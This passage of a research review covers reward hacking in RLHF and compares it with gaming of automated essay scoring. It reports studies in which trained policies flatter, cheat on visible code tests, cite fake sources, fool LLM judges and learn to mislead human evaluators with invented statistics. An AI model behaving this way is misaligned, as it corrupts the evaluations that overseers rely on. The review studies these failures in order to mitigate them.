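But Wolf and colleagues didn't run the procedure that Gao's formula describes. Their most successful version restarted from the base policy every round, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. The version that continued from the latest policy is closer to Gao's procedure, but it trained for all 6,000 steps in each round, long enough to go past the peak. A proper test would stop each round early, refresh the reward model and continue from the latest policy.

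The plateau could have several causes. A reward model with 70 million parameters may be too small to learn everything the gold model rewards, however many comparisons it is trained on. The narrowing gap also leaves less room for improvement. Near-ties may have made the later comparisons less informative, as in the Llama 2 project. The better results with 160 million parameters suggest that size was at least part of the problem.

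Average scores can also hide a difference at the top of the scale. Two reward models can give the same average score even if one gives a few gamed responses a very high score, and training will push the policy towards those responses. Wolf and colleagues therefore put both sets of scores on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. With all the data included, the difference shrank at first in each round, then grew as the policy moved further away. It grew fastest in the first round.

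When the researchers used only the newest data, the two score distributions stayed close throughout the last round, yet gold reward was lower than when they kept all the data. This can happen because the test compares only the overall distributions, which could be identical even if the two reward models disagreed about every response.

The experiment was also small. Meta's current preference models started from a network with 70 billion parameters, 1,000 times as many as Wolf and colleagues' smaller reward models, and the Llama 2 project collected more than 250 times as many comparisons. Larger reward models might reach the plateau later or at a higher level, but larger policies might find exploits that a small one can't. Gao and colleagues warned that their curve may no longer hold if policies become able to deliberately manipulate the reward model.

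The simulated labeller also makes the results more favourable, because its score defines true quality. No response can exploit it, whereas human labellers make mistakes. The remaining overoptimisation therefore can't come from labelling errors.

### Restarting the policy

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, continuing from the latest policy was the worst choice, though a developer might expect it to save time because that policy has already learned a great deal. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Results improved every round when the researchers sampled data the same way but restarted from the base policy.

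They attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring responses among a policy's samples more likely, so it has little to favour when the samples are nearly identical. Suppose a policy has learned to open its answers with flattery and writes a plain answer only once in 10,000 attempts. A round of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 responses, so there is an 82% chance that none of them is plain and the labellers have no chance to choose a plain answer over a flattering one.

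Adding old data may not help much, because the Bradley-Terry fit uses only the differences within each pair. If the old pairs contain two plain answers and the new pairs contain two flattering ones, no labeller has compared a plain answer with a flattering one, and the reward model has no data on which is better. A developer can avoid this by pairing responses from different models. The two policies in *RLHF Workflow* make this possible, and Nie and colleagues sometimes draw the alternative response from a pool of other models.

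Wolf and colleagues also tried blending the policies' parameters:

new starting point = (1 − η) × previous starting point + η × latest policy

When η is 1, training continues from the latest policy, and when it is 0, training returns to the previous starting point. With values in between, average gold reward improved steadily over the four rounds, especially with the larger reward model, but the most severely overoptimised runs did not recover. The KL penalty may have made recovery harder, because in these versions it measured distance from the new starting point, so it penalised moving away from any flaws the policy had when the round began.

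Restarting the policy in each round means it must relearn everything useful. Restarting also removes habits from the policy without correcting any flaw in the reward model. If the new reward model still overrates flattery, the restarted policy can learn flattery again. Restarting therefore works only if the new comparisons have improved the reward model, as they evidently had in this experiment.

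Testing organisations have no equivalent. Pearson can change its template list, but it can't return test takers and coaches to how they wrote before they learned about templates.

### Early stopping and KL limits

A developer can also stop training before gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty has much the same effect. When they varied its size, the policy stopped at different distances, but gold reward at any given distance did not measurably change. The penalty raised the reward model's score at the same distance, with no matching gain in gold reward. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

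Deciding when to stop training requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score. For the version that used only comparisons from the original policy, Asghari and colleagues saved copies of the policy during training and kept the one their simulated labeller preferred on separate prompts. Outside a simulation, this means paying people to compare the copies. Meta uses such comparisons along with live trials, which are slower but don't rely on the reward model.

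Aouad and colleagues propose setting the limit in advance by letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Four times as much data would then allow about 1.4 more nats. This increase is not directly comparable to the hundreds of nats in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, because Aouad and colleagues' tests included best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses moves a policy only about 6 nats, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for a similar improvement. A developer therefore can't use a limit from one method for the other.

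Early stopping, like the KL penalty, limits real improvement along with gaming. At the peak of Gao's curve, a further step raises the reward model's score but not gold reward, so from there on the policy gains more from gaming than from good work. Stopping there protects the current policy but leaves the reward model with the same flaws, which a policy trained against it for longer would exploit.

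## Retraining a reward model on exploits already found

In iterated RLHF, labellers compare whatever the policy writes. A developer can instead target known exploits, pairing each with a better response and retraining the reward model on those pairs. This is the closest counterpart to retraining an essay scorer on gamed essays. Two teams have tried this with reward models and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

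### Training a second policy to find exploits

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) present a method called Adv-RM. They train a separate policy, the attacker, to write bad responses that a chosen reward model scores highly. To avoid asking a person about each response, they use a second reward model as a check. The attacker's reward is

target model's score − λ × second model's score

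provided the target scores the response above the starting policy's average for that prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. Suppose λ is 10 (the team tried values from 8 to 12), and an average response scores 0 on both models. A response that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the second model earns the attacker 21.5. One that scores 1.5 on both earns −13.5, so the attacker has no reason to write good responses.

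Disagreement between two reward models is a poor sign of low quality in ordinary text. In a simulation with a gold reward model, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was only −0.05 for the starting policy's responses, but −0.70 for the attacker's responses, where disagreement was much larger. The team therefore keeps only responses with extreme disagreement.

The attack worked on three leading reward models, one from Skywork with 27 billion parameters and two from NVIDIA with 70 billion and 340 billion. Human annotators checked about 50 pairs of responses for each model and preferred the response it had scored lower in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs, respectively. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to text without punctuation.

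To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each exploit with an above-average response from the starting policy and label the exploit as worse. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, so they stopped.

Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as usual, but their best performance was only slightly higher, so the repair mostly postponed the decline. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacker's responses were too alike. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

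### Retraining on a policy's own bad habits

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The team, at the health technology company Sword Health, worked on a policy that writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient. They trained the reward model on about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations. They measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

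While the policy trained, a language model listed 20 bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. They included asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length, and explaining why an exercise works when the patient hadn't asked. The researchers then built about 15,000 new pairs from responses to the same prompts. In each pair, the preferred response showed none of the listed habits and scored in the old reward model's top quarter, while the rejected response showed at least one habit.

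The team retrained the reward model on the old and new data together. Its accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against it, the MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, as had happened with the original reward model. A new search found 15 habits, which the team describes as mostly different from the first 20.

The two lists overlap more than that suggests, since six of the 15 entries on the new list closely match entries on the old one. "Stacked multi-part questions" is on both, and another new entry describes the same habit in other words. Of the other four, two concern restating what the patient said, one unrequested clinical explanations, and one questions with a menu of answers. Some of the old exploits therefore probably survived the retraining.

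Both the overlap and the differences between the lists could have other causes, however. The instructions to the language model that compiled the lists mentioned stacked questions and length inflation as typical faults, which may have encouraged it to report them again. And a second search could produce a different list even if the reward model hadn't changed. When the team trained a policy on whole conversations with the original reward model, the resulting 13 habits only partly matched the first list. Counting how often the new policy showed each of the original 20 habits would be a better test of what the retraining removed.

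One of the new exploits looks like an overcorrection. The policy sometimes closed a conversation with a single word, such as "Night." Many of the original 20 habits involved long-windedness, so the preferred responses in the new pairs were probably shorter than the rejected ones. A reward model can fit such pairs by learning to favor short replies.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Bukharin's team counts delaying the decline as an improvement, while Baldo and colleagues treat any decline within a 200-step run as a failure, so the same reward model could pass the first test and fail the second. A threefold delay is useful to a developer who planned to stop early, but the policy can still learn to exploit the reward model if training continues.

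The Adv-RM attack failed after two rounds, but exploits may have remained. The attacker earns a high reward only where the two reward models disagree, so it misses any exploit that both overrate, as Bukharin's team acknowledges. An essay-scoring equivalent would be hiring one coach to beat the scoring engine and retraining the engine until that coach can no longer do so.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured how well a defence against one attack works against others. They edited rejected responses for up to 512 steps to try to make them outscore the preferred ones. HotFlip, an attack that uses the reward model's gradients to choose which words to swap, succeeded 95.3% of the time against an ordinary reward model and 68.3% against one trained to resist it. Another attack, which uses a language model to find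 plausible substitute words, succeeded 99.3% of the time against the ordinary model and 97.0% against the one trained on HotFlip.

The training gave some protection against the second attack, which needed an average of 76 edits instead of 49. But Tamber and colleagues also found that reward models look more robust than they are when the attacker is allowed fewer edits, so an attack may fail because the attacker stopped too early.

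The exploits were also very different. Adv-RM mostly found text that any reader would reject, so the label on each pair was almost certainly right. Baldo's team dealt with habits that become tiresome only when repeated across hundreds of replies. A counsellor may have good reason to ask two questions at once, and a reply that does so can be better than one that doesn't. A language model decided which replies showed a bad habit, and no psychologist checked the new pairs, so some labels were probably wrong.

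A third experiment falls between the two. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also trained an attacker, but theirs was trained to get a high reward while evading a detector called the auditor. The auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good. In one version, they retrained the reward model on the attacker's responses. In another, they left the reward model unchanged and used the auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious responses. They also ran Adv-RM for comparison.

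These results are for one 8-billion-parameter policy. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and cheating on code means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

| Behaviour | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Adv-RM | Retrained on attacker's responses | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
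| Cheating on code | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining on the attacker's responses removed about 73% of the sycophancy that ordinary RLHF had added, 79% of the extra length and 46% of the extra cheating. The policy still cheated on nearly a third of the coding tasks. The auditor, which is Beigi and colleagues' own method, did better on every measure. However, they froze it before training the final policy, so a policy that trained for longer might learn to evade it. Their results are the clearest evidence that retraining on known exploits substantially reduces them but leaves many in place.

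None of these experiments tested full iterated RLHF. Baldo's team retrained the reward model once, collected no new human labels, and chose the preferred responses partly by the old reward model's scores. If the old model overrated something that wasn't on the list of habits, the retrained model could learn the same mistake from the new pairs. Adv-RM also uses the target model to help choose its preferred responses and collects no new human labels, but it looks for new exploits after each repair.

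In full iterated RLHF, psychologists would compare the new policy's replies. They would presumably prefer a warm goodnight to "Night.", and the next reward model could learn from that preference. The counselling experiment would be a good place to run several rounds of this and check whether the best MindEval score comes later and rises each time. Wolf and colleagues found improvement over four such rounds with a simulated labeller, so a single failed retraining is weak evidence against iterated RLHF.

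### Why test accuracy says so little about exploits

Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed in either of the first two experiments, so a developer could not have told from accuracy alone which repair worked better. The Adv-RM repair raised the score on RewardBench, a standard collection of such pairs, from 83.29 to 83.99, and policy training then lasted two to three times as long. Baldo's retraining raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and the policy still learned to exploit the reward model.

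One problem is distribution shift. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that RLHF applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs, which may be very different from those in the benchmark.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of each error. Suppose one reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and overrates the worse response by 0.1 points in each of the other 20. A second ranks 90 correctly, but overrates one kind of response by 5 points. The second is more accurate, yet it rewards the policy much more for producing bad text.

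In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models with higher accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark tended to improve the policies trained on them less. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts predicted the improvement much better.

Tamber's team found a similar mismatch in the other direction. Their most heavily defended reward model predicted ordinary held-out preferences slightly worse than an undefended one, but it produced better policies. With the weaker of two KL penalties, a language-model judge preferred responses from the policy trained with the defended model in 46.5% of comparisons and responses from the other policy in 42.5%, with the rest tied. The difference is small, but a developer who chose the reward model with the lower held-out loss would have ended up with the worse policy.

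The most direct test of robustness is to train a policy against the reward model and see how long quality keeps rising. Bukharin's team calls this the only known reliable way to measure it. The test requires a full training run and a separate measure of quality, so developers use held-out accuracy instead.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo's team proposes leaving the reward model alone and correcting its scores while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

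1. Every five training steps, a large language model receives 32 recent responses with their reward scores.
2. It looks for a bad habit that high-scoring responses share and describes it as a penalty. It must find the habit in responses to at least two prompts, and a second check rejects penalties that duplicate existing ones.
3. A smaller language model checks every new response against the current penalties. Each penalty that applies takes 0.5 off the reward.
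4. If none of the sampled responses in a step triggers a penalty, the program drops it from the list.

The list plays a similar role to Pearson's collection of templates, since it can grow without anyone refitting the main scorer. But Dynalize can add a habit within a few training steps because it has access to everything the policy writes.

The team also tested Dynalize on short stories, using a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 on a creative-writing benchmark for the best saved version of each policy and for the last one, after 200 steps.

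| Task and version | Reward model only | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best (1–6) | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, final (1–6) | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, best (0–100) | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, final (0–100) | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Dynalize's final policies scored higher than the best policies trained on the reward model alone, so stopping ordinary training at the best point would not have matched them. Dynalize's scores still fell from their peak on both tasks, but much less than scores did without the penalties.

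The exploits the policy found in stories often involved the plot. Villains changed sides after one short speech, epilogues went on long after the ending, and heroes turned out to have cosmic importance. Without penalties, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scores. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum where the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

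In counselling, the policy trained without penalties ended up showing at least one listed habit in over 90% of its replies, and averaged more than four per reply. With Dynalize, the average was below two. Multi-turn conversations, which let the reward model see the policy's earlier replies, did not prevent the problem. Dynalize also helped when used with the retrained reward model.

Dynalize can only penalize habits that have already appeared. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose just as fast with Dynalize as without it, until a penalty covered that opening. The most common habits never disappeared, so their penalties had to stay and the list of penalties tended to grow. Checking every response also takes computing time. The researchers tested only one task at a time.

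The benchmark results also need some caution. The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patients and rated the counselling. Simple favouritism by one judge is an unlikely explanation, because two other language models rated the same conversations and also favoured Dynalize, by 0.46 and 0.64 points averaged over the last quarter of training, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. But about half of GLM 5.2's 0.45 came from a single criterion, which rewards natural replies without formulaic phrases. Clinical accuracy and competence improved by only 0.19. The penalties clearly made the policy less repetitive, but the evidence that they made it a better counsellor is weaker. Ratings from psychologists would help assess the quality of its counselling.

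### Fresh policies and longer training

A repaired reward model may work well only with the policy used to repair it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing a learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run.

The researchers varied how long the original policy trained between batches of preference labels, but kept the number of labels the same. More training made the original policy run better, but it made new policies trained on the frozen reward model run worse. They suspect that the labels covered too little bad behaviour. Once the original policy runs well, most of its clips are good, so the reward model gets few comparisons between stumbling and running, even though a new policy begins by stumbling.

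In a simpler task, where the policy had to stay inside one of two rooms, averaging five reward models solved the problem. With one reward model, some new policies did better than the original, but almost as many did much worse. McKinney and colleagues warn that either result might not carry over to larger systems. A language model also begins RLHF already able to write, so the first problem may be milder there. Still, their explanation fits the success of Wolf's approach, which keeps all the old comparisons and restarts the policy every round, because the early data covers the kinds of text that a restarted policy writes.

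In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ran the same kind of test on repaired rewards. They began with flawed rewards written by people. One, for self-driving cars on a motorway, rewarded average speed, and the cars learned to block the slip road so that no one could join the traffic. In each round, the researchers used simulated preferences between the current policy's behaviour and a reference policy's to learn a correction, which they added to the original reward.

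A comparison shows that one behaviour is better than another, but a reward model can fit it either by raising the better one's score or by lowering the worse one's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the worse one's score, and they discourage any change to the original reward where it already ranks a pair correctly. Without these two constraints, the repaired reward overrated poor actions that happened to occur in the reference policy's behaviour. The reward model in the counselling experiment may have made a similar error, if it learned to favour short replies because the preferred examples were short.

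The researchers then trained new policies on the repaired rewards for traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. All three produced nearly optimal behaviour, which is better than one might expect from McKinney's results. Training for longer than in the repair process did no harm in traffic control and helped in the pandemic task, but performance in insulin dosing eventually deteriorated.

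The team suggests training any new policy for about as many steps as the repair process used. The experiments used control tasks with three random starts each, so the safe number of steps for a language model could be quite different. But a developer who repairs a reward model and then trains a policy on it for many more steps than the repair used cannot assume that the repair will hold.

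## Human judgement as a limit on retraining

A scorer retrained on gamed texts copies the labellers' decisions about what those texts deserve, mistakes included.

Suppose an essay built from a template deserves a 2. Raters who recognise the template give it a 2, the others give it a 4, and 60% of raters recognise it. The average label is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8

An engine trained to minimise squared error, with unlimited examples and every feature it needs, will give such essays a 2.8. If it used to give them a 4, retraining has removed 1.2 of the two undeserved points. More labels from the same raters will not remove the other 0.8, because the engine already predicts their scores accurately.

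Taking a majority vote among several raters helps only if most of them recognise the template. With five raters per essay and 60% recognition, the average majority label falls to 2.6. With 40% recognition, it rises from 3.2 to 3.4. Both figures assume that raters err independently, which they often don't. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Five independent raters of that quality would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right only 80.6% of the time, apparently because people tended to get the same sentences wrong.

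Comparisons have a similar threshold at one half. If 60% of labellers see through a gamed response, the honest one gets a higher reward, but the gap is too small. If only 40% do, the gamed one gets the higher reward, and training pushes the policy towards the exploit.

### Why one rater may not recognise a template

Pearson's raters often give a new template the benefit of the doubt, which is reasonable. Some people write well-organised essays that make rather general claims without having memorised anything, and a rater would need to compare an essay with other people's to be sure whether it follows a memorised template.

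Samant and colleagues point out that Pearson's raters mark responses one after another, which adds noise to the labels. A rater might pass the first two copies of a template and flag the third. Unless someone goes back to correct the first two, they stay in the training data labelled as honest essays. This is probably one reason the raters agreed on only about 77% of responses.

Suppose 100 of 50,000 essays use a new template, and a testing organisation divides the essays at random among 50 raters, so that each rater sees two of the 100 on average. If raters recognise the template only from the third such essay they read, they will label about 27 of the 100 correctly. One person who read all 100 would label 98 correctly. New templates are rarest when they first appear, so the labels are worst when an update would be most useful.

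A program can help by grouping essays that share passages and giving each group to one rater. Pearson could use its existing searches for shared passages this way to correct old labels.

People who compare chatbot responses have the same difficulty with habits that become annoying only when repeated, like those in the counselling experiment by Baldo's team.

### How people mark formulaic essays

Raters may not need to recognise a template to mark it correctly. GRE raters are trained to look past shell text and judge the ideas around it, so they could give an empty essay a low mark without suspecting that the writer had memorised it. This may be why Bejar and colleagues found no effect of shell language when they had GRE essays rescored. They found general leniency instead, which ETS lists among the common errors of human raters, but leniency makes gaming more worthwhile only if raters are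 more lenient towards gamed essays than towards others.

The rescoring compared one set of human marks with another, so it could have missed the effect of shell language if that language had impressed both sets of raters equally.

Other ETS researchers also attribute much of the disagreement between human and machine scores to faults in the engine. In *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups*, Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014) examined why e-rater and human raters scored some groups of GRE test takers differently. They concluded that e-rater was less severe than people on grammatical errors, tended to overvalue long essays and occasionally undervalued content. The human marks therefore contained information that the engine did not use.

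Test takers seem less convinced that people are hard to fool. *Test-takers have a say*, a 2023 interview study, lists the same eight interviewees as using speaking templates in both AI-scored and human-scored tests. Their choice shows only that they expected templates to help, or at least not to hurt.

### ETS's test with AI-generated essays

A more direct comparison of raters and engine comes from Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*. They had ten language models write 100 essays each on two GRE questions, with no instruction beyond the question and a length of about 500 words. Expert GRE raters marked the 2,000 essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that any came from AI, and e-rater scored them too. These are average scores for five of the models:

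| Model | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Gemini | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Original Llama (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater gave higher average scores than human raters did to all ten models. The gap was largest for the original Llama. Human raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave about the same share a 4 or higher. Vicuna is a version of that model with further training, which raised the human raters' scores by about two points but e-rater's by only half a point.

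Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, attributes the gap to e-rater's training on human essays, where good grammar and organisation usually accompany good reasoning. AI can produce grammatical, well-organised essays without good reasoning. He adds that the problem mainly concerns unsupervised writing, because a supervised test can keep AI tools out.

The labels therefore do not limit retraining on the original Llama's essays. An engine could learn a great deal from human marks of about 2, provided that its features can separate those essays from good ones.

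It is less clear whether human raters scored GPT-4o's essays accurately. They gave 61% of them a 5 or 6, and the study has no independent measure of what the essays deserved. If polished prose also sways people a little, the average of 4.67 is too high, and an engine retrained on these marks would overscore such essays too. Researchers could test this by giving some of the essays to raters with unlimited time, or by adding language errors without changing the arguments and measuring how far the marks for reasoning fall.

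These essays also came from models that were simply answering the question. The researchers had not trained them to impress GRE raters.

### Wen's experiment on misleading evaluators

Training against a reward model fitted to human judgements could teach a policy to fool both the reward model and people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a policy with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy of similar size wrote short programs.

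Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments on this task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose that rule because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average in a pilot study.

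35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged responses from the policies before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten per program, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last column below covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses accepted |
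|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' own accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators became less accurate than chance, so a new round of labels from them would have done more harm than good. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

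The trained policy invented statistics, picked passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and contradicted itself less often. Its programs were harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. Policies rewarded for true correctness misled people far less when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

### Problems with the experiment

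Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages. Neither the policy nor the reward model could usually identify the right answer, so the policy could learn little except persuasion. In their rerun, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

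They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. With the newer policy and the shortened passages, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore account for most of the improvement.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the limited information as part of a realistic evaluation. This is partly reasonable, because a person with three minutes can't read 5,000 tokens either; that would require reading well over 1,000 words a minute. But human evaluators can search the passage for a quotation, and a developer would be unlikely to train a policy on questions the policy can't answer.

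The critique does not undermine all of Wen's findings. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Truncation was milder in the programming task, where it affected roughly a third of the problems, but a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

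Wen's results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading policies, but better evidence of what happens when neither the reward nor the labeller can check an answer properly. Iterated RLHF is least likely to help in that case. Wolf's four-round simulation could not test this case, because its labeller was never fooled. Neither Wen's team nor its critics tried a second round with fresh human labels, which would show whether evaluators learn to spot the policy's misleading tactics faster than training produces new ones.

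Later work points to the same risk on other tasks. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives a simple example of how this can happen. An answer with invented references looks as well sourced as one with real references until somebody looks them up, and preference labellers usually don't.

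### Showing raters what a detector found

The most obvious aid for essay raters is the detector's result, which Pearson planned to show its raters as a short label. Suppose the label raises recognition from 60% to 90% for templates on the detector's list. In the example at the start of this section, their excess score falls from 0.8 to 0.2. But if a reassuring label lowers recognition to 40% for unlisted templates, their excess score rises to 1.2. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.7, only slightly below the original 0.8, and test takers have good reason to switch to unlisted templates.

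How raters see the information may matter as much as its accuracy. Jain's team compared ten forms of assistance from an AI fact-checker. Raters relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. For essays, that would suggest showing a rater the matching passages from other responses instead of the label "significant evidence of gaming". The rater could then see the repetition and decide how much of the essay was the writer's own.

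Detectors can also use a language model's internal activations. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that was nearly perfect at finding faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs written after RLHF. A detector trained on one kind of deception may not work on another, though the activations may still contain a usable signal.

### More time and more expertise

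Extra time helps raters when the evidence is in the text they are reading. Three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers in Wen's reading task, so patient reading was evidently enough to settle those questions. Extra time helps less with spotting templates, because a rater who spends an hour on one essay learns nothing about the others.

Another way to give labellers more information is to wait for the outcome. *RLHS* (2025) studied shoppers who took advice from a chatbot, and trained one version on ratings informed by what would happen after the purchase. Shoppers were slightly more satisfied at first with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, which is the problem the method is meant to address. In tests outside its training domain, the version trained with hindsight did better than ordinary RLHF on every measure. The approach suits advice with a quick and visible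 result, but an exam essay and a chatbot's view on a historical question have no such result.

Experts can see faults that other people miss, as GRE raters did with the original Llama's essays. But Wen's evaluators were experienced too, and the programmers among them still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs. That study did not vary expertise, so it can't show how much more accurate specialists would have been.

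Experts are too expensive to mark every essay, but a few expert marks can reveal a bias. In the template example, once an expert had established what 25 known template essays deserved, routine marks on those essays would be enough to estimate the 0.8-point excess to within about 0.2. Finding the essays is harder, because a random sample contains few that use a rare template.

### AI as assistant or judge

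A developer can also divide the work between people and AI. On 1,918 sentences, Jain's fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those 280 and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the human raters search results and quotations raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%.

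These were ordinary chatbot sentences that nobody had optimised to fool the checker. A policy trained against the combined system would gain most from claims the AI accepts with high confidence, since no person would see them. The correct labels also came from human raters, though more careful ones, so the accuracy figures leave out any mistakes those raters shared with the AI.

Replacing people with an AI judge removes the time limit and most of the cost. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before deciding train much better policies than judges that don't, as measured by a separate gold-standard judge. But with enough training, a policy with only 8 billion parameters learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A weaker policy can therefore still exploit a more capable labeller if it is trained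 for long enough. An AI labeller would also make the same mistake on every copy of an exploit, whereas human raters sometimes disagree about one.

AI help can also make human raters worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of having human raters. In Jain's experiments, as raters improved with practice, search results and quotations stopped helping them, and assistance that pushed a particular verdict made them less accurate. A developer who tests an aid on new raters would therefore have to test it again on the same people months later.

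## When repeated retraining settles and when it does not

Even with perfect labels, a retrained scorer can go out of date once writers learn how it behaves and change how they write. The organisation retrains it on the new texts, and the writers adapt again. Computer scientists have worked out conditions under which this cycle settles. They have also studied when writing well becomes a better use of effort than gaming. This is a separate question because retraining can settle on a scorer that still rewards gaming.

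### Stable points

Predictions can change the outcomes they predict. A bank that considers a loan applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study what happens when an organisation keeps retraining a model on data the model has influenced.

Let θ stand for the scorer's parameters. D(θ) is the distribution of texts and correct scores that results when an organisation uses that scorer. One round of retraining is

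new θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(old θ)

where the loss is a measure of prediction error. A stable point is a θ for which this step returns the same θ. No other parameters would fit the resulting texts better, so retraining changes nothing.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the scorer. If the parameters move by one unit, the data moves by at most ε units, where the distance is how far one would have to shift the data points, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one.
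- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A sharply curved loss has a well-defined lowest point, so a small change in the data can't move the best parameters far.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. With a low β, new data has only a mild effect on the fit.

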